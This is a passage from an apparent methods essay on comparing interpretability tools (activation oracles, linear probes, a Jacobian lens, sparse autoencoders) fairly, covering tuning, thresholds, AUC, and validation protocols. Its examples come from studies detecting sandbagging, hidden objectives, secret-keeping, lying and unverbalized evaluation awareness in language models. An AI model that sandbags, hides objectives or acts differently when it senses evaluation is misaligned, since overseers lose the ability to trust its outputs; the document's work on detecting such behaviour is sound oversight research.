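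The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues multiply each activation by a fixed constant and put it in place of a token's input embedding. Bauer and colleagues note that this team tried a range of injection strengths and found the results quite sensitive to the choice. When Bauer and colleagues ran their own comparison on Qwen3-8B, autoencoder-style injection always did considerably worse than the oracle formula, though they did not test this formally. A badly matched constant could produce the same result, so their runs are weak evidence against the autoencoder style itself.

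### Question wording

The wording of a question can change a verbalizer's score as much as some training settings do. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their autoencoders into question-answering oracles, simple rewordings shifted scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. In their task on sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, they could ask the oracle why the assistant gave its answer, or whether it did so out of ethical concern. The second question contains a hypothesis, so a fair black-box baseline would ask the model about the same hypothesis.

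If two questions differ by 10 points in true accuracy, always picking the better one gains 5 points on average over picking at random. Most of this gain comes from tuning, but it makes the comparison unequal if the other method was tested with only one question.

On the secret-keeping tasks, the oracle had two candidate questions, while the black-box baselines had five kinds of tool, including prompt injection and fuzzing, with pipelines that Cywiński and colleagues had optimized by hand for each task. The oracle matched or beat the best of these baselines on two of the three tasks. Unequal effort on prompts can't explain this, because most of the effort went to the baselines.

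The form of the question can determine which method performs best. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave them only a person's name and had an oracle read the activations. To check what the models had learned, they also questioned them directly.

| Form of question | Fine-tuned model, asked directly | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, such as "What is this person's favorite food?" | Over 80% | About 14% for open models |
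| Yes or no | About 55%, with 50% expected by chance | Higher than the model itself for Llama and Qwen |

The models could state the facts when asked open-ended questions, but a researcher who used only yes-or-no questions could wrongly report that oracles extract knowledge that direct questioning misses. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the facts may not be robustly encoded in the activations. The models may also lean towards one answer in the yes-or-no format, which would lower their accuracy even if they gave each answer a slightly higher probability when it was correct.

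For their tests on seven unfamiliar classification datasets, Karvonen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write around 20 paraphrases of each question template, and they tested every example with three of them, picked at random. The resulting score reflects performance with a typical wording rather than the best one, though a typical wording may still suit one method better than another. The untrained model, which served as the Patchscope baseline, scored near chance on these datasets, and the researchers think this is probably due to sensitivity to prompt format rather than a basic inability. A large lead over such a baseline is weak evidence for a method unless researchers have also searched for a prompt that suits the baseline.

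### Accuracy, AUC and the decision threshold

Bauer and colleagues tested whether an oracle could detect sycophancy from a model's reasoning. The original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but its AUC was 0.83. Oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" regardless of the question.

Let $m$ be the oracle's score for the token "Yes" minus its score for "No", so the oracle answers "Yes" when $m$ is above 0. Suppose $m$ is −1, −2 and −4 for three sycophantic responses and −3, −5 and −6 for three non-sycophantic ones. The oracle answers "No" for all six, and half of its answers are right. But the sycophantic response has the higher $m$ in eight of the nine pairs of one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic response, so the AUC is 0.89. Moving the threshold from 0 to −2.5 would make five of the six answers right.

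A probe rarely has this problem, because training sets a sensible threshold by fitting the constant $b$ to labelled examples. Comparing a probe's accuracy with an oracle's therefore also compares a fitted threshold with an unfitted one. If $m$ has a normal distribution with the same spread in both classes, an AUC of 0.83 corresponds to an accuracy of 75 per cent at the best threshold. On a balanced test, the oracle would lose 25 percentage points of accuracy because of its threshold alone.

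Bauer and colleagues recommend AUC for yes-or-no tasks and found it much less sensitive than accuracy to the question's wording. AUC suits a comparison in which labels are available, since a researcher could also use a few of them to set the oracle's threshold. An auditor with no labels would read the oracle's answers as given, so the accuracy of 0.50 is more realistic for her. Black-box questioning should use the same scoring rule as the oracle, because a model questioned directly may also say "No" too readily.

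Labels can help with more than setting the threshold. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles fairly consistently matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. Some of a probe's lead over an off-the-shelf oracle may therefore come from training on task-specific labels rather than from a better way of reading activations.

Thresholds can also be applied to open-ended answers. On Taboo, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per item and accepted one only if at least eight agreed. Only 19.4 per cent of items passed this filter. Of the accepted answers, 94.3 per cent were correct, compared with 46.6 per cent without the filter. Because the filtered oracle named the word correctly on only about 18 per cent of all items, it would be misleading to compare its 94.3 per cent with the accuracy of a method that has to answer every time.

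When a language model grades reports, its rubric acts as the threshold. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model with a hidden objective and counted a run as a success if the report identified the root cause. They found that an earlier rubric gave too little credit to evidence from activations, so they added a clause allowing it. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the automatic grader agreed with them, and then froze it. The clause could help only agents with tools for reading activations. But it can't fully explain the autoencoders' success, because agents with sparse autoencoders were graded under the same clause and did not reliably improve.

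### A baseline with a tuned steering strength

The older method had the tuning when Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracle with the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed to find out what a model was fine-tuned on. It starts from the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations at token position $j$:

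$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{t,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{t,j}\right)$$

Minder and colleagues take this average over 10,000 unrelated texts at the middle layer, for the first five tokens. They then interpret it with a logit lens, a Patchscope and steering. The logit lens needs no strength setting because the final normalization removes the vector's length. The Patchscope needs a scale, which a language model chooses. To steer the fine-tuned model, they add $\alpha\bar\delta_j$ at every token while it answers 20 ordinary prompts. An agent built on GPT-5 studies the results, questions both models within a fixed limit and guesses the purpose of the fine-tuning.

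A steering method tested at only one default strength $\alpha$ could fail either because the push is too weak or because it makes the text degenerate. Jung and colleagues steered two models with a probe's direction at six strengths, each double the last. In OLMo, steering had a reliable effect in both directions only at the two highest strengths. In Gemma, it had no significant effect at the three lowest. At the fourth, most of the stories had degenerated, and steering in either direction made events that change a relationship less common, although one direction should have made them more common. At the fifth, all the stories had degenerated.

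Minder and colleagues set the steering strength $\alpha$ separately, using binary search to find the highest value at which a second language model still judges the steered text coherent. Karvonen and colleagues observe that the tool works best when this search, which takes about 100 trial runs, pushes the model close to incoherence. They asked their oracle one fixed question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", and gave the agent ten of its answers.

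The search favoured the baseline, but it did not inflate the baseline's score through selection optimism, because it optimised for coherent text and never used the audit grade or the true purpose of the fine-tuning. An auditor with no answer key could therefore run it. The baseline's improvement was real, but it required extra computing time. The oracle could have been given a similar search, for instance by keeping the question whose answers agreed most often across samples, although consistent answers can still be wrong.

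Both methods averaged about 2 out of 5, and could hardly have scored higher on these models. An agent earned 2 for naming the topic of the fine-tuning, such as medicine, and had to notice that something was wrong with the model to earn more. Karvonen and colleagues had mixed ordinary conversations into half of the fine-tuning data to avoid the unusually readable traces that Minder and colleagues had found in narrowly trained models. As a result, only one of their six models showed significant misalignment outside its topic, in 18 per cent of its answers. In the original study, which used models without this mixture, an agent with the Activation Difference Lens earned a 5 on a model trained to give risky financial advice. The oracle reached the same grade as the baseline without a search, which supports the claim that it is easier to set up. No one has tested whether it can match a tuned baseline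 on a model with more to find.

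## One benchmark in which probes, a lens and an oracle chose settings by different rules

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes, the Jacobian Lens and an Activation Oracle on the same model and prompts, but chose each method's settings by a different rule. They also published two controls and detailed scores, so readers can estimate how much the choice of settings affected the results.

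### The model and the task

The researchers altered Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 64 layers, to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognizes that it is being evaluated. The model rarely mentions the evaluation in its written reasoning. The task is to use activations recorded before the sign to predict whether the answer will contain it.

The main results come from four sets of prompts:

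- **BBH**, reasoning problems (the model marked 63 per cent of its answers);
- **WildChat**, real users' messages to a chatbot (15 per cent);
- **EvalAwareBench**, harmful requests with or without added signs of a test (12 per cent);
- **Triggers**, requests containing placeholders that hint at a test (5 per cent).

Donnelly and colleagues scored each method by its median AUC across the four sets. They read activations at 11 positions, from the first token of the user's message to a point 16 tokens into the answer. They built every method on the original model, so no method was built with information about what the marker meant.

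### How the researchers chose the settings

Four of the ten probes are directions between the average activations for prompts stating that the model is deployed and those for prompts stating that it is being tested. The other six were trained on the original model's reasoning, in which a second language model, the judge, had labelled remarks about being tested. For each probe and position, the researchers chose the layer with the highest AUC on held-out reasoning labelled by the judge, and used that layer on all four benchmarks.

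The Jacobian Lens turns the vector at layer $\ell$ into a probability for every vocabulary token:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ holds the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final layer, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling before the unembedding matrix. The researchers still needed a readout, a rule for turning these probabilities into one score. Their best one compares a list $E$ of words such as "exam" and "benchmark" with a list $D$ of words such as "customer" and "production":

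$$S = \frac{1}{35}\sum_{\ell=24}^{58}\left[\ln\sum_{w\in E}p_\ell(w) - \ln\sum_{w\in D}p_\ell(w)\right]$$

The layer range comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which found that the lens gives noisy output in early layers and mostly predicts the next token in the last ones. Donnelly and colleagues converted that range to Qwen's depth without using their own labels. But they tried 22 readouts, with different word lists and ways of combining them, and picked the one with the highest median AUC on the four test benchmarks.

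The researchers gave the oracle an activation and asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The score was the oracle's preference for the word "evaluation" minus its preference for "deployment". They tried three depths, two forms of the question (with and without an instruction to answer in one word) and three scores (one for each order of the two options, plus their average). This gave 18 readouts, and they again picked the one with the best median AUC on the test benchmarks.

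| | Probes | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Chosen for each probe and position on separate judge-labelled data, then frozen | Average over a range fixed by earlier work | Best of three depths, by test score |
| Version | Best of ten probes, by test score | Best of 22 readouts, by test score | Best of 18 readouts, including the three depths, by test score |
| Position | Picked from 11 using the results | Picked from 11 using the results | Picked from 11 using the results |
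| Control allowed a similar choice | 12 neutral directions, with the same layer selection | None reported | Oracle with its training switched off, with its own best of 18 |

The choice of layers can't have inflated the probes' scores, because neither the marker nor the test benchmarks influenced it. But the rule tuned the layers to the judge's labels rather than to the marker. Donnelly and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.26 between what the original model wrote about being tested and the marker on the same prompts. It was 0.42 for remarks that a question looked like a test and −0.09 for remarks that the user meant to test the model. A layer that suits the judge's labels may therefore be a poor one for the marker, which puts the probes at a disadvantage against readouts chosen on the marker.

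Choosing the position took more judgment than picking the highest score. Donnelly and colleagues name the assistant header, the last token before the model starts to reason, as the strongest position for all three methods. Yet one probe had a higher median at the first token of the user's message (0.687) than any probe had at the header. There were good reasons not to present that result as detection, because the vector there can depend only on the system prompt and the first word of the message.

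### The scores at the assistant header

The table gives the AUC of each family's chosen version at the header, with the lens readout that earlier work had published for comparison.

| Benchmark | Best probe | Best lens readout | Published lens readout | Best oracle readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.702 |
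| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.632 |

The lens ranks first by median, the probe second and the oracle third. But each family leads on one of the first three benchmarks, and none is clearly better than chance on Triggers.

The overall scores compare the methods on different benchmarks, because each is the median of four scores, which is the average of the middle two. The probe's 0.661 is the average of its scores on WildChat and Triggers, the lens's 0.717 is the average for BBH and EvalAwareBench, and the oracle's 0.632 is the average for WildChat and EvalAwareBench.

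A further problem with BBH is that its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973. Donnelly and colleagues warn about this for activations at the start of the prompt, but later vectors can also carry information about the first word or the question format that goes with it. Without BBH, the medians would be 0.657 for the lens, 0.562 for the oracle and 0.527 for the probe, which reverses the order of the oracle and the probe.

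The choice of version affected the scores more than the differences between the families did. The best lens readout beat the published one by 0.186, more than three times the lens's lead over the best probe. The ten probes averaged 0.551 at the header, 0.110 below the best of them. Two probes trained on the same data scored 0.642 and 0.477, although they differed only in how they were fitted and in the resulting layer.

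Some of the lens's improvement is probably a real tuning gain. The published readout looks for the words "fictional" and "simulation", which suit contrived stories such as the blackmail scenario, where the lens's inventors had found "fake" and "fictional" among the top-ranked words. But the marker mostly follows signs that a question comes from an exam, which the longer word list covers better. Because the settings were chosen and scored on the same four benchmarks, the 0.186 can't be divided into tuning gain and selection optimism.

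### An oracle with its training switched off

When the oracle's adapter (the weights added in training) is switched off, the original model answers the same question about the same activation without the oracle training, much like the Patchscope baseline of Karvonen and colleagues. The difference between the two scores should measure what the training added.

On the readout that worked best for the trained oracle, the adapter-off model scored 0.362, so training appears to have added 0.270. But Donnelly and colleagues had picked that readout because it suited the trained oracle. When they let the adapter-off model have its own best of the 18, it reached 0.580:

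$$0.632 - 0.362 = 0.270 \qquad\qquad 0.632 - 0.580 = 0.052$$

About four-fifths of the apparent benefit of training came from letting only one side choose its settings, which readers could not have known without the extra control. Donnelly and colleagues published this second figure right after the more favorable one and concluded that the oracle adds at most a small amount of information beyond what the base model provides.

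The 0.362 is also an odd baseline because it is well below chance. An AUC below 0.5 means the score separates the two groups but ranks them the wrong way round. Reversing the score's sign would give an AUC of 0.638, slightly above the trained oracle's 0.632. The reversed score would have a higher AUC than the oracle on WildChat, BBH and EvalAwareBench, though by only 0.004 to 0.007 on two of them.

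This doesn't make the adapter-off model the better detector, since an auditor without labels wouldn't know to reverse its answers. Training might have been useful just for making the answer "evaluation" correspond to actual evaluations. But the trained oracle's answers are sometimes reversed too. On EvalAwareBench, the winning readout scored 0.702 at the header and 0.332 at the start of the reasoning, the next position tested. At the first token of BBH prompts, it scored 0.967 with no added system prompt and 0.103 with the standard one.

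### Neutral directions with the probes' choice of layer

For the probes, the researchers took 12 directions they call neutral and chose a layer for each at every position, as they had for the real probes. At the assistant header, the neutral directions averaged 0.523, and their 95th percentile was 0.692, higher than the best real probe's 0.661.

An uninformative direction can score so high because almost any direction in a model's activations varies somewhat with a prompt's subject or format, and within a benchmark these may predict the marker. Such a score would stay high on more prompts from the same benchmark, so a confidence interval based on the number of prompts doesn't account for this effect. For the best probe on WildChat, that interval runs from 0.763 to 0.826.

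The 95th percentile is a demanding threshold, though. Donnelly and colleagues calculated it separately on each benchmark and then took the median of the four results. A neutral direction that ranks near the top on one benchmark may rank low on another, so fewer than 5 per cent of neutral directions would probably have a median above 0.692.

However, the 0.661 comes from the best of ten probes, so the fair comparison is with the best of ten neutral directions. If neutral directions' scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten unrelated ones would have an expected median AUC of about 0.63 if a direction's results on the four benchmarks are independent, and about 0.72 if they rise and fall together. The best probe falls within that range. Both figures are rough estimates from only 12 directions, and they would be lower if the ten directions were related to one another, as the real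 probes are.

The other positions don't settle the matter. The best probe exceeded the neutral 95th percentile at four of the 11. If the threshold really were exceeded by 5 per cent of neutral directions, ten unrelated ones would produce about the same number:

$$11 \times \left(1 - 0.95^{10}\right) \approx 4.4$$

The true share is probably smaller, so four may be slightly more than expected by chance. Two of the four positions are the first token of the user's message and the average of its last ten tokens. A probe at either position may respond to how the prompt is worded.

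The control shows that a search among uninformative directions could produce about the same median as the best probe, but it does not rule out that the probes contain information about evaluation awareness.

### Why the ranking doesn't hold

Donnelly and colleagues conclude only that no method reliably predicts the marker. Ranking the methods by their medians would mean comparing scores that involved different amounts of selection. The researchers chose the lens and oracle readouts on the marker, but the probes' layers on the judge's labels. The lens readout was chosen from the most versions, and the lens is the only family without a control chosen from equally many, so no one knows how high the best of 22 readouts built from irrelevant words would have scored.

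The researchers picked the lens and oracle readouts under the standard system prompt, but they also published AUCs under other system prompts, which allow a partial check. The table shows the medians of these AUCs for prompts with an added line telling the model either that it is being evaluated or that a customer is using it.

| System prompt | Lens | Best probe | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
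| With a line about evaluation | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| With a line about deployment | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The lens ranks first in all three rows, while the order of the probe and the oracle changes. This is some evidence that the lens readout wasn't picked because of a few lucky answers. The evidence is weaker than it looks because all three rows use the same user prompts, so word lists that happen to suit the subjects and formats of these four benchmarks will suit them under every system prompt.

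Three other benchmarks played no part in choosing the readouts: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) and IFEval (instructions to follow exactly). The published results cover four combinations of these benchmarks and system prompts. At the header, the chosen lens readout scored between 0.49 and 0.59 on these combinations and the chosen oracle readout between 0.44 and 0.52, with the lens ahead in three of the four. The questions within MMLU are much alike, which makes marked and unmarked answers harder to tell apart, so selection may not explain the whole drop. Still, these results give little support for the lens's 0.717 and even less for a firm ranking of the methods.

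### The conclusion that survives

The finding that no method is reliable doesn't depend on the ranking. Choosing versions and positions by test score inflates methods' scores, and the methods chosen this way still did poorly.

Even the best lens result, an AUC of 0.821, would be of limited use to an auditor. If the scores for marked and unmarked WildChat answers are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that catches 80 per cent of the marked answers would also flag about a third of the unmarked ones. Since only 15 per cent of answers carry the marker, about seven in ten flags would be false alarms.

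The finding applies to the versions tested, and better settings might change it. The oracle received one vector at a time. Karvonen and colleagues gave theirs the full sequence on secret-keeping tasks, and Bauer and colleagues propose using activations from several layers and token positions. The tested oracle also used the original training recipe, which Bauer and colleagues have since improved. The lens used a layer range found in other models, while the probes used layers tuned to the judge's labels.

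Some of the failures may also be due to the marker. It largely tracks the idea of evaluation, since telling the model that it is not being evaluated cuts the marker rate to below 1 per cent on every benchmark. On Triggers, however, the original model's reasoning described the user as wanting to test it in 27 per cent of the cases judged, while the altered model marked only 5 per cent of its answers. A method that correctly detected this kind of suspicion could still score near chance there.

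## Choosing settings on a shared validation split

The benchmark in the last section can't support a ranking of the methods, because the researchers chose each method's settings by a different rule. The simplest remedy is to choose every method's settings on one set of labelled examples, then score the methods with those settings on another set.

### The protocol

The researcher first writes down the configurations she will try for each method, the metric she will use and how she will break ties. The rest can run as a program:

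```
groups = items that share a prompt, template or source
train, validation, test = split(groups)

for each method m:
    for each configuration c in list[m]:
        reader[m, c] = fit(m, c, train)    # skip if m needs no fitting
        v[m, c] = metric(reader[m, c], validation)
    best[m] = configuration with the highest v[m, c]

freeze best
for each method m:
    report metric(reader[m, best[m]], test)    # once only
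```

A list made in advance stops a researcher from writing a sixth question for the oracle after seeing the first five fail on the test set. She can still experiment freely on the training data before making it.

The split has to keep near-duplicates in the same set. Suppose a researcher has a dataset of 200 statements, each in five paraphrases, and assigns the 1,000 items at random, 60 per cent to training and 20 per cent each to validation and test. About 97 per cent of the test items will then have at least one paraphrase in the training set. A probe can score well by memorizing the statements, and tuning on the validation set will favour a weak penalty that allows this. An oracle that was not trained on these statements does not benefit from the overlap, so a random split favours the probe even if the rest of the protocol is fair.

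The metric must also be the same for every method. If a researcher chose the probe's layer by AUC and the oracle's question by accuracy, she might pick a question that only offsets the oracle's tendency to answer "No", even when another question ranks the cases better.

Some researchers refit the chosen configuration on the combined training and validation data before testing it. This is legitimate, but it gives extra examples only to methods that need fitting. Researchers who revise anything after seeing the test results need new data for the final score.

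### Adding a new method to a toolkit

Kantamneni and colleagues used a shared validation score to test whether someone who already has several good probing methods would gain anything from sparse autoencoders. They call the design a "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow.

Let $P$ be the existing methods and $P'$ the same methods plus the new one. For each dataset, the researcher takes the method with the best validation AUC from each set and compares their test AUCs:

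$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{p^*(P')} - \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{p^*(P)}, \qquad p^*(P) = \arg\max_{p\in P}\mathrm{AUC}^{\text{val}}_p$$

Adding a method to a toolkit can never lower the best validation AUC, but it can lower the test AUC of the selected method. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.88 on test data, and an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 and 0.86. If we add the autoencoder probe to a toolkit that had only logistic regression and select by validation AUC, we choose the probe, and test AUC falls by 0.02.

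The existing toolkit had five methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 10 hyperparameter settings for each. They added autoencoder probes of three widths that read either 16 or 128 features, and compared the toolkits under several conditions.

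| Condition | What the researchers varied | How they compared methods | Effect of autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without | Slight decrease |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | Toolkit with and without | No average gain |
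| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one autoencoder probe | No meaningful gain |
| Changed inputs | Translated or altered test prompts, eight datasets | Logistic regression against one autoencoder probe | Often worse |

Under standard conditions, the larger toolkit picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. On the other 99, $\Delta$ was exactly zero, so the average over all datasets is about an eighth of the average over the 14. A small average change can therefore hide a larger effect on the datasets where the new method is used. A method that matches logistic regression everywhere but never beats it also gets no credit. This design suits a practitioner deciding which methods to add, but not someone asking how much information each method can extract.

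Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several autoencoder probes at once could make the larger toolkit perform worse, since each added probe is another chance to pick one whose validation score is high only by luck. They also compared the best autoencoder probe directly with the baselines, and it still did worse than they did.

With very few training examples, most methods had a perfect validation AUC. The researchers broke these ties in favour of autoencoders, so the lack of a gain in this setting can't be because autoencoders weren't chosen from the toolkit. A tie rule can decide much of a comparison when the validation data are few or easy, so the plan should state the rule.

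The team warns that anyone who builds probes from many autoencoders and keeps the one with the best test AUC could wrongly conclude that autoencoders beat the baselines. They admit to a mild form of this, since they used test AUC under standard conditions to choose the autoencoders and number of features they used later. Chance probably had little influence on the choice, because they were looking for trends across all the datasets, whose test sets average 1,945 examples. Any bias would have favoured the autoencoders, which still did worse than the baselines.

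### Nested cross-validation for small datasets

Splitting only 100 labelled examples into training, validation and test sets would leave perhaps 20 for choosing settings and 20 for scoring the methods. Nested cross-validation uses every example for both purposes, but never in the same round.

The researcher divides the data into, say, five outer folds and sets one aside. She runs an ordinary cross-validation on the other four to choose the settings, which is the inner loop. She then refits the method with those settings on all four folds and scores it on the fifth. After doing this for each fold, she averages the five scores:

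$$\hat A = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} A\big(f_{\hat c_j,\,-j};\, D_j\big)$$

Here $D_j$ is the held-out fold, $\hat c_j$ is the configuration chosen without $D_j$, $f_{\hat c_j,\,-j}$ is the method fitted without $D_j$, and $A$ is the score.

Varma and Simon tested the idea on random data in which the two classes did not differ, so no classifier could truly do better than chance. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone had defined the procedure before their paper as the "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".

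The five folds may lead to five different configurations, so the average describes the whole procedure of choosing and fitting rather than one particular probe. This is still the right quantity for comparing methods that a user would have to tune. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* considers treating the choice of method as one more setting in the inner loop, but warns that this takes a lot of computation and gives results that are hard to interpret.

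Nesting is most useful when a wide search uses fewer than a few hundred examples. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* warns of significantly optimistic performance estimates in that setting. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* suggests that nesting may be unnecessary when only a few stable models are compared.

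Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used the method on a dataset of this size. Llama 3.3 70B replied with a clarifying question to 42 of 100 prompts that posed a mild conflict of values, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise. He trained probes to predict these replies from the vector at the last prompt token. Overfitting was a serious risk because each vector had 8,192 entries and there were only 100 examples.

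He measured accuracy with five outer folds and chose the L2 penalty strength in an inner loop. To estimate the accuracy expected by chance, he repeated the whole procedure with 200 shuffles of the labels at each layer. From layer 16 onwards, accuracy on the real labels was higher than in all 200 shuffled runs.

Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, and the abstract reports the peak, 0.87. Jalal-Kamali writes that the scoring data informed no choice about the probe. This is true of the penalty, but the abstract's figure comes from the layer that scored highest on those same data.

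The resulting bias is small. He probed every fourth layer, which gives 11 layers on the plateau. If they were all equally good and their errors had a correlation between 0.8 and 0.95, the best would score about 1 to 3 points too high. As a control, he trained the same kind of probe on a much smaller Llama model that had not written the replies, and that probe reached 0.72. Selection can explain only a little of the gap between the two probes. He could have removed the bias by choosing the layer in the inner loop along with the penalty.

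His folds were stratified, so each had about the same class proportions. Stratifying doesn't keep near-duplicates together. If several prompts in such a dataset came from one template, they could still fall on both sides of a split, in both the inner and outer loops.

Nested cross-validation takes little compute for probes. With ten penalty values and five inner folds, each run would fit 255 probes, and Jalal-Kamali's 20 layers with their shuffled runs would need about a million fits of a very small model. Nested cross-validation would be impractical for choosing an Activation Oracle's learning rate, but not for choosing its question or reading layer. The researcher can score every question on every item once, then choose the best question on four folds and test it on the fifth without running the oracle again.

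### When the validation data differ from the test

The main objection to choosing settings on a validation set is that it helps only if the validation set resembles the test set. Kantamneni and colleagues dropped their toolkit design for this reason when they tested noisy labels and changed inputs, although these two conditions cause different problems.

Suppose the classes are balanced and a random fraction $\rho$ of the validation labels is wrong. A method with a true AUC of $A$ will then have an expected AUC of

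$$A_{\text{noisy}} = \tfrac12 + (1-2\rho)\left(A - \tfrac12\right)$$

The better method still has the higher expected score, but its lead shrinks. With 30 per cent of the labels flipped, a lead of 0.05 becomes 0.02, which is easy to miss with a small validation set. More validation data would solve this problem.

More validation data of the same kind can't solve the problem of test inputs that differ from it. In one of the eight datasets, the task was to detect whether a text contained the phrase "living room". Kantamneni and colleagues trained on English text, tested on French translations, and evaluated eight autoencoder features separately. The feature that did best on the English validation data had an AUC of 1.00 there and 0.64 in French. The second best fell from 0.92 to 0.45, the lowest French score of the eight. The sixth, which seemed to respond to laboratory equipment, did best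 in French at 0.65. The English scores would have given little indication of which feature to use in French.

After the researchers gave up the shared validation score, they had to pick the competitors another way. For the changed inputs, they used an autoencoder with feature descriptions on a public website. A different autoencoder had done better in their earlier tests, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to autoencoders.

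### Two lie detectors with a different layer rule

A validation set can also be so easy that it fails to separate good settings from bad ones. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared ten probes for detecting false statements, including one of their own. For each probe, they held out part of its training data and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUC on that part. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, this gave layers between 18 and 34 for eight probes, but layers 4 and 5 for the other two.

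Both exceptions came from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The instruction probe was trained on true statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. A classifier could separate these examples by detecting the instruction alone, which probably takes very few layers. The self-description probe used a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", answered "Yes" and "No", so there was hardly any data for choosing a layer.

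Von Klinski and colleagues replaced these layers with 22 and 36, which gave the best results on a separate set of role-playing dialogues where a character has a reason to lie. They reported scores at both layers on five tests. The first two tests use false answers the model gave while playing someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and true answers it gave as an ordinary assistant. The first test keeps each answer under its own system prompt, and the second puts both under the role's prompt. In the other three, the true answer is the less likely one, contradicts a belief of the character the model is playing, or breaks a formatting instruction.

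| Test | Instruction probe, layer 4 | Instruction probe, layer 22 | Self-description probe, layer 5 | Self-description probe, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role, separate prompts | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Role, same prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| Truth unlikely | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| Truth against character's belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| Truth against instruction | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

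von Klinski and colleagues describe the change as giving the two probes an advantage. The results are more mixed than that. The instruction probe's average over the five tests fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.52, and the self-description probe's rose from 0.43 to 0.49. What increased was the distance from chance in either direction, from an average of 0.05 to 0.22 for the first probe and from 0.07 to 0.31 for the second.

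The choice of layer affects how one explains the failures. At layer 4, the instruction probe seems to detect almost nothing. Someone who had kept the original rule would have missed the result at layer 22, where the probe ranks answers that follow the formatting instruction as more truthful than correct answers that break it. This result supports the researchers' argument that many lie detectors respond to obedience.

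The change mostly corrects a problem. The role-playing dialogues were not part of the five tests, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used the same procedure, and readers can see both sets of results. The change also doesn't affect the top of the ranking, because the new probe scored at least 0.976 on all five tests.

But it is also a new asymmetry, since only two probes had their layers chosen on lies told in a role, which is close to what the first two tests measure. The other eight might have improved too. The researchers could have chosen every probe's layer on those dialogues, or kept the original rule and limited it to layers 16 to 64 for every probe. The limit would have ruled out layers 4 and 5 without any extra labels. It would not have changed the other eight probes' layers, because each was already the earliest layer with the highest score. Researchers who expect such failures can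 put the limit in their plan before they see any results.

### Choosing on other tasks

Another option is to choose settings on tasks that are not used in the test. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used 41 datasets of correct and incorrect answers for training and for choosing settings. They then tested on eight such datasets from three other kinds of task: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion.

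They first showed that a probe trained and tuned on a single dataset can fail on others. They trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions and tuned it on validation data from the same source. The probe was 82 per cent accurate on TruthfulQA but 54 per cent accurate on the eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63 per cent in both cases, which was 19 points below the probe on TruthfulQA and 9 points above it on the other datasets.

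When trained and tuned on the 41 datasets, the same kind of probe reached 69 per cent on the eight test datasets, compared with 65 per cent for asking the model. Liu and colleagues changed the training data and the tuning data together, so these figures don't show how much the better tuning contributed. The comparison was also uneven, because the team tried six combinations of settings for the probe but describes no search over the wording of the question.

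Choosing settings on other tasks keeps the test data out of the choice and resembles the position of an auditor who has solved older cases but not the present one. But the settings only have to be good on average, so a layer that works well across 41 datasets may be wrong for the one being tested. A method whose best settings vary greatly between tasks will score lower than it would under ordinary validation. That lower score is the relevant one if the user would also have to choose settings on other tasks.

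### Labels used only for choosing

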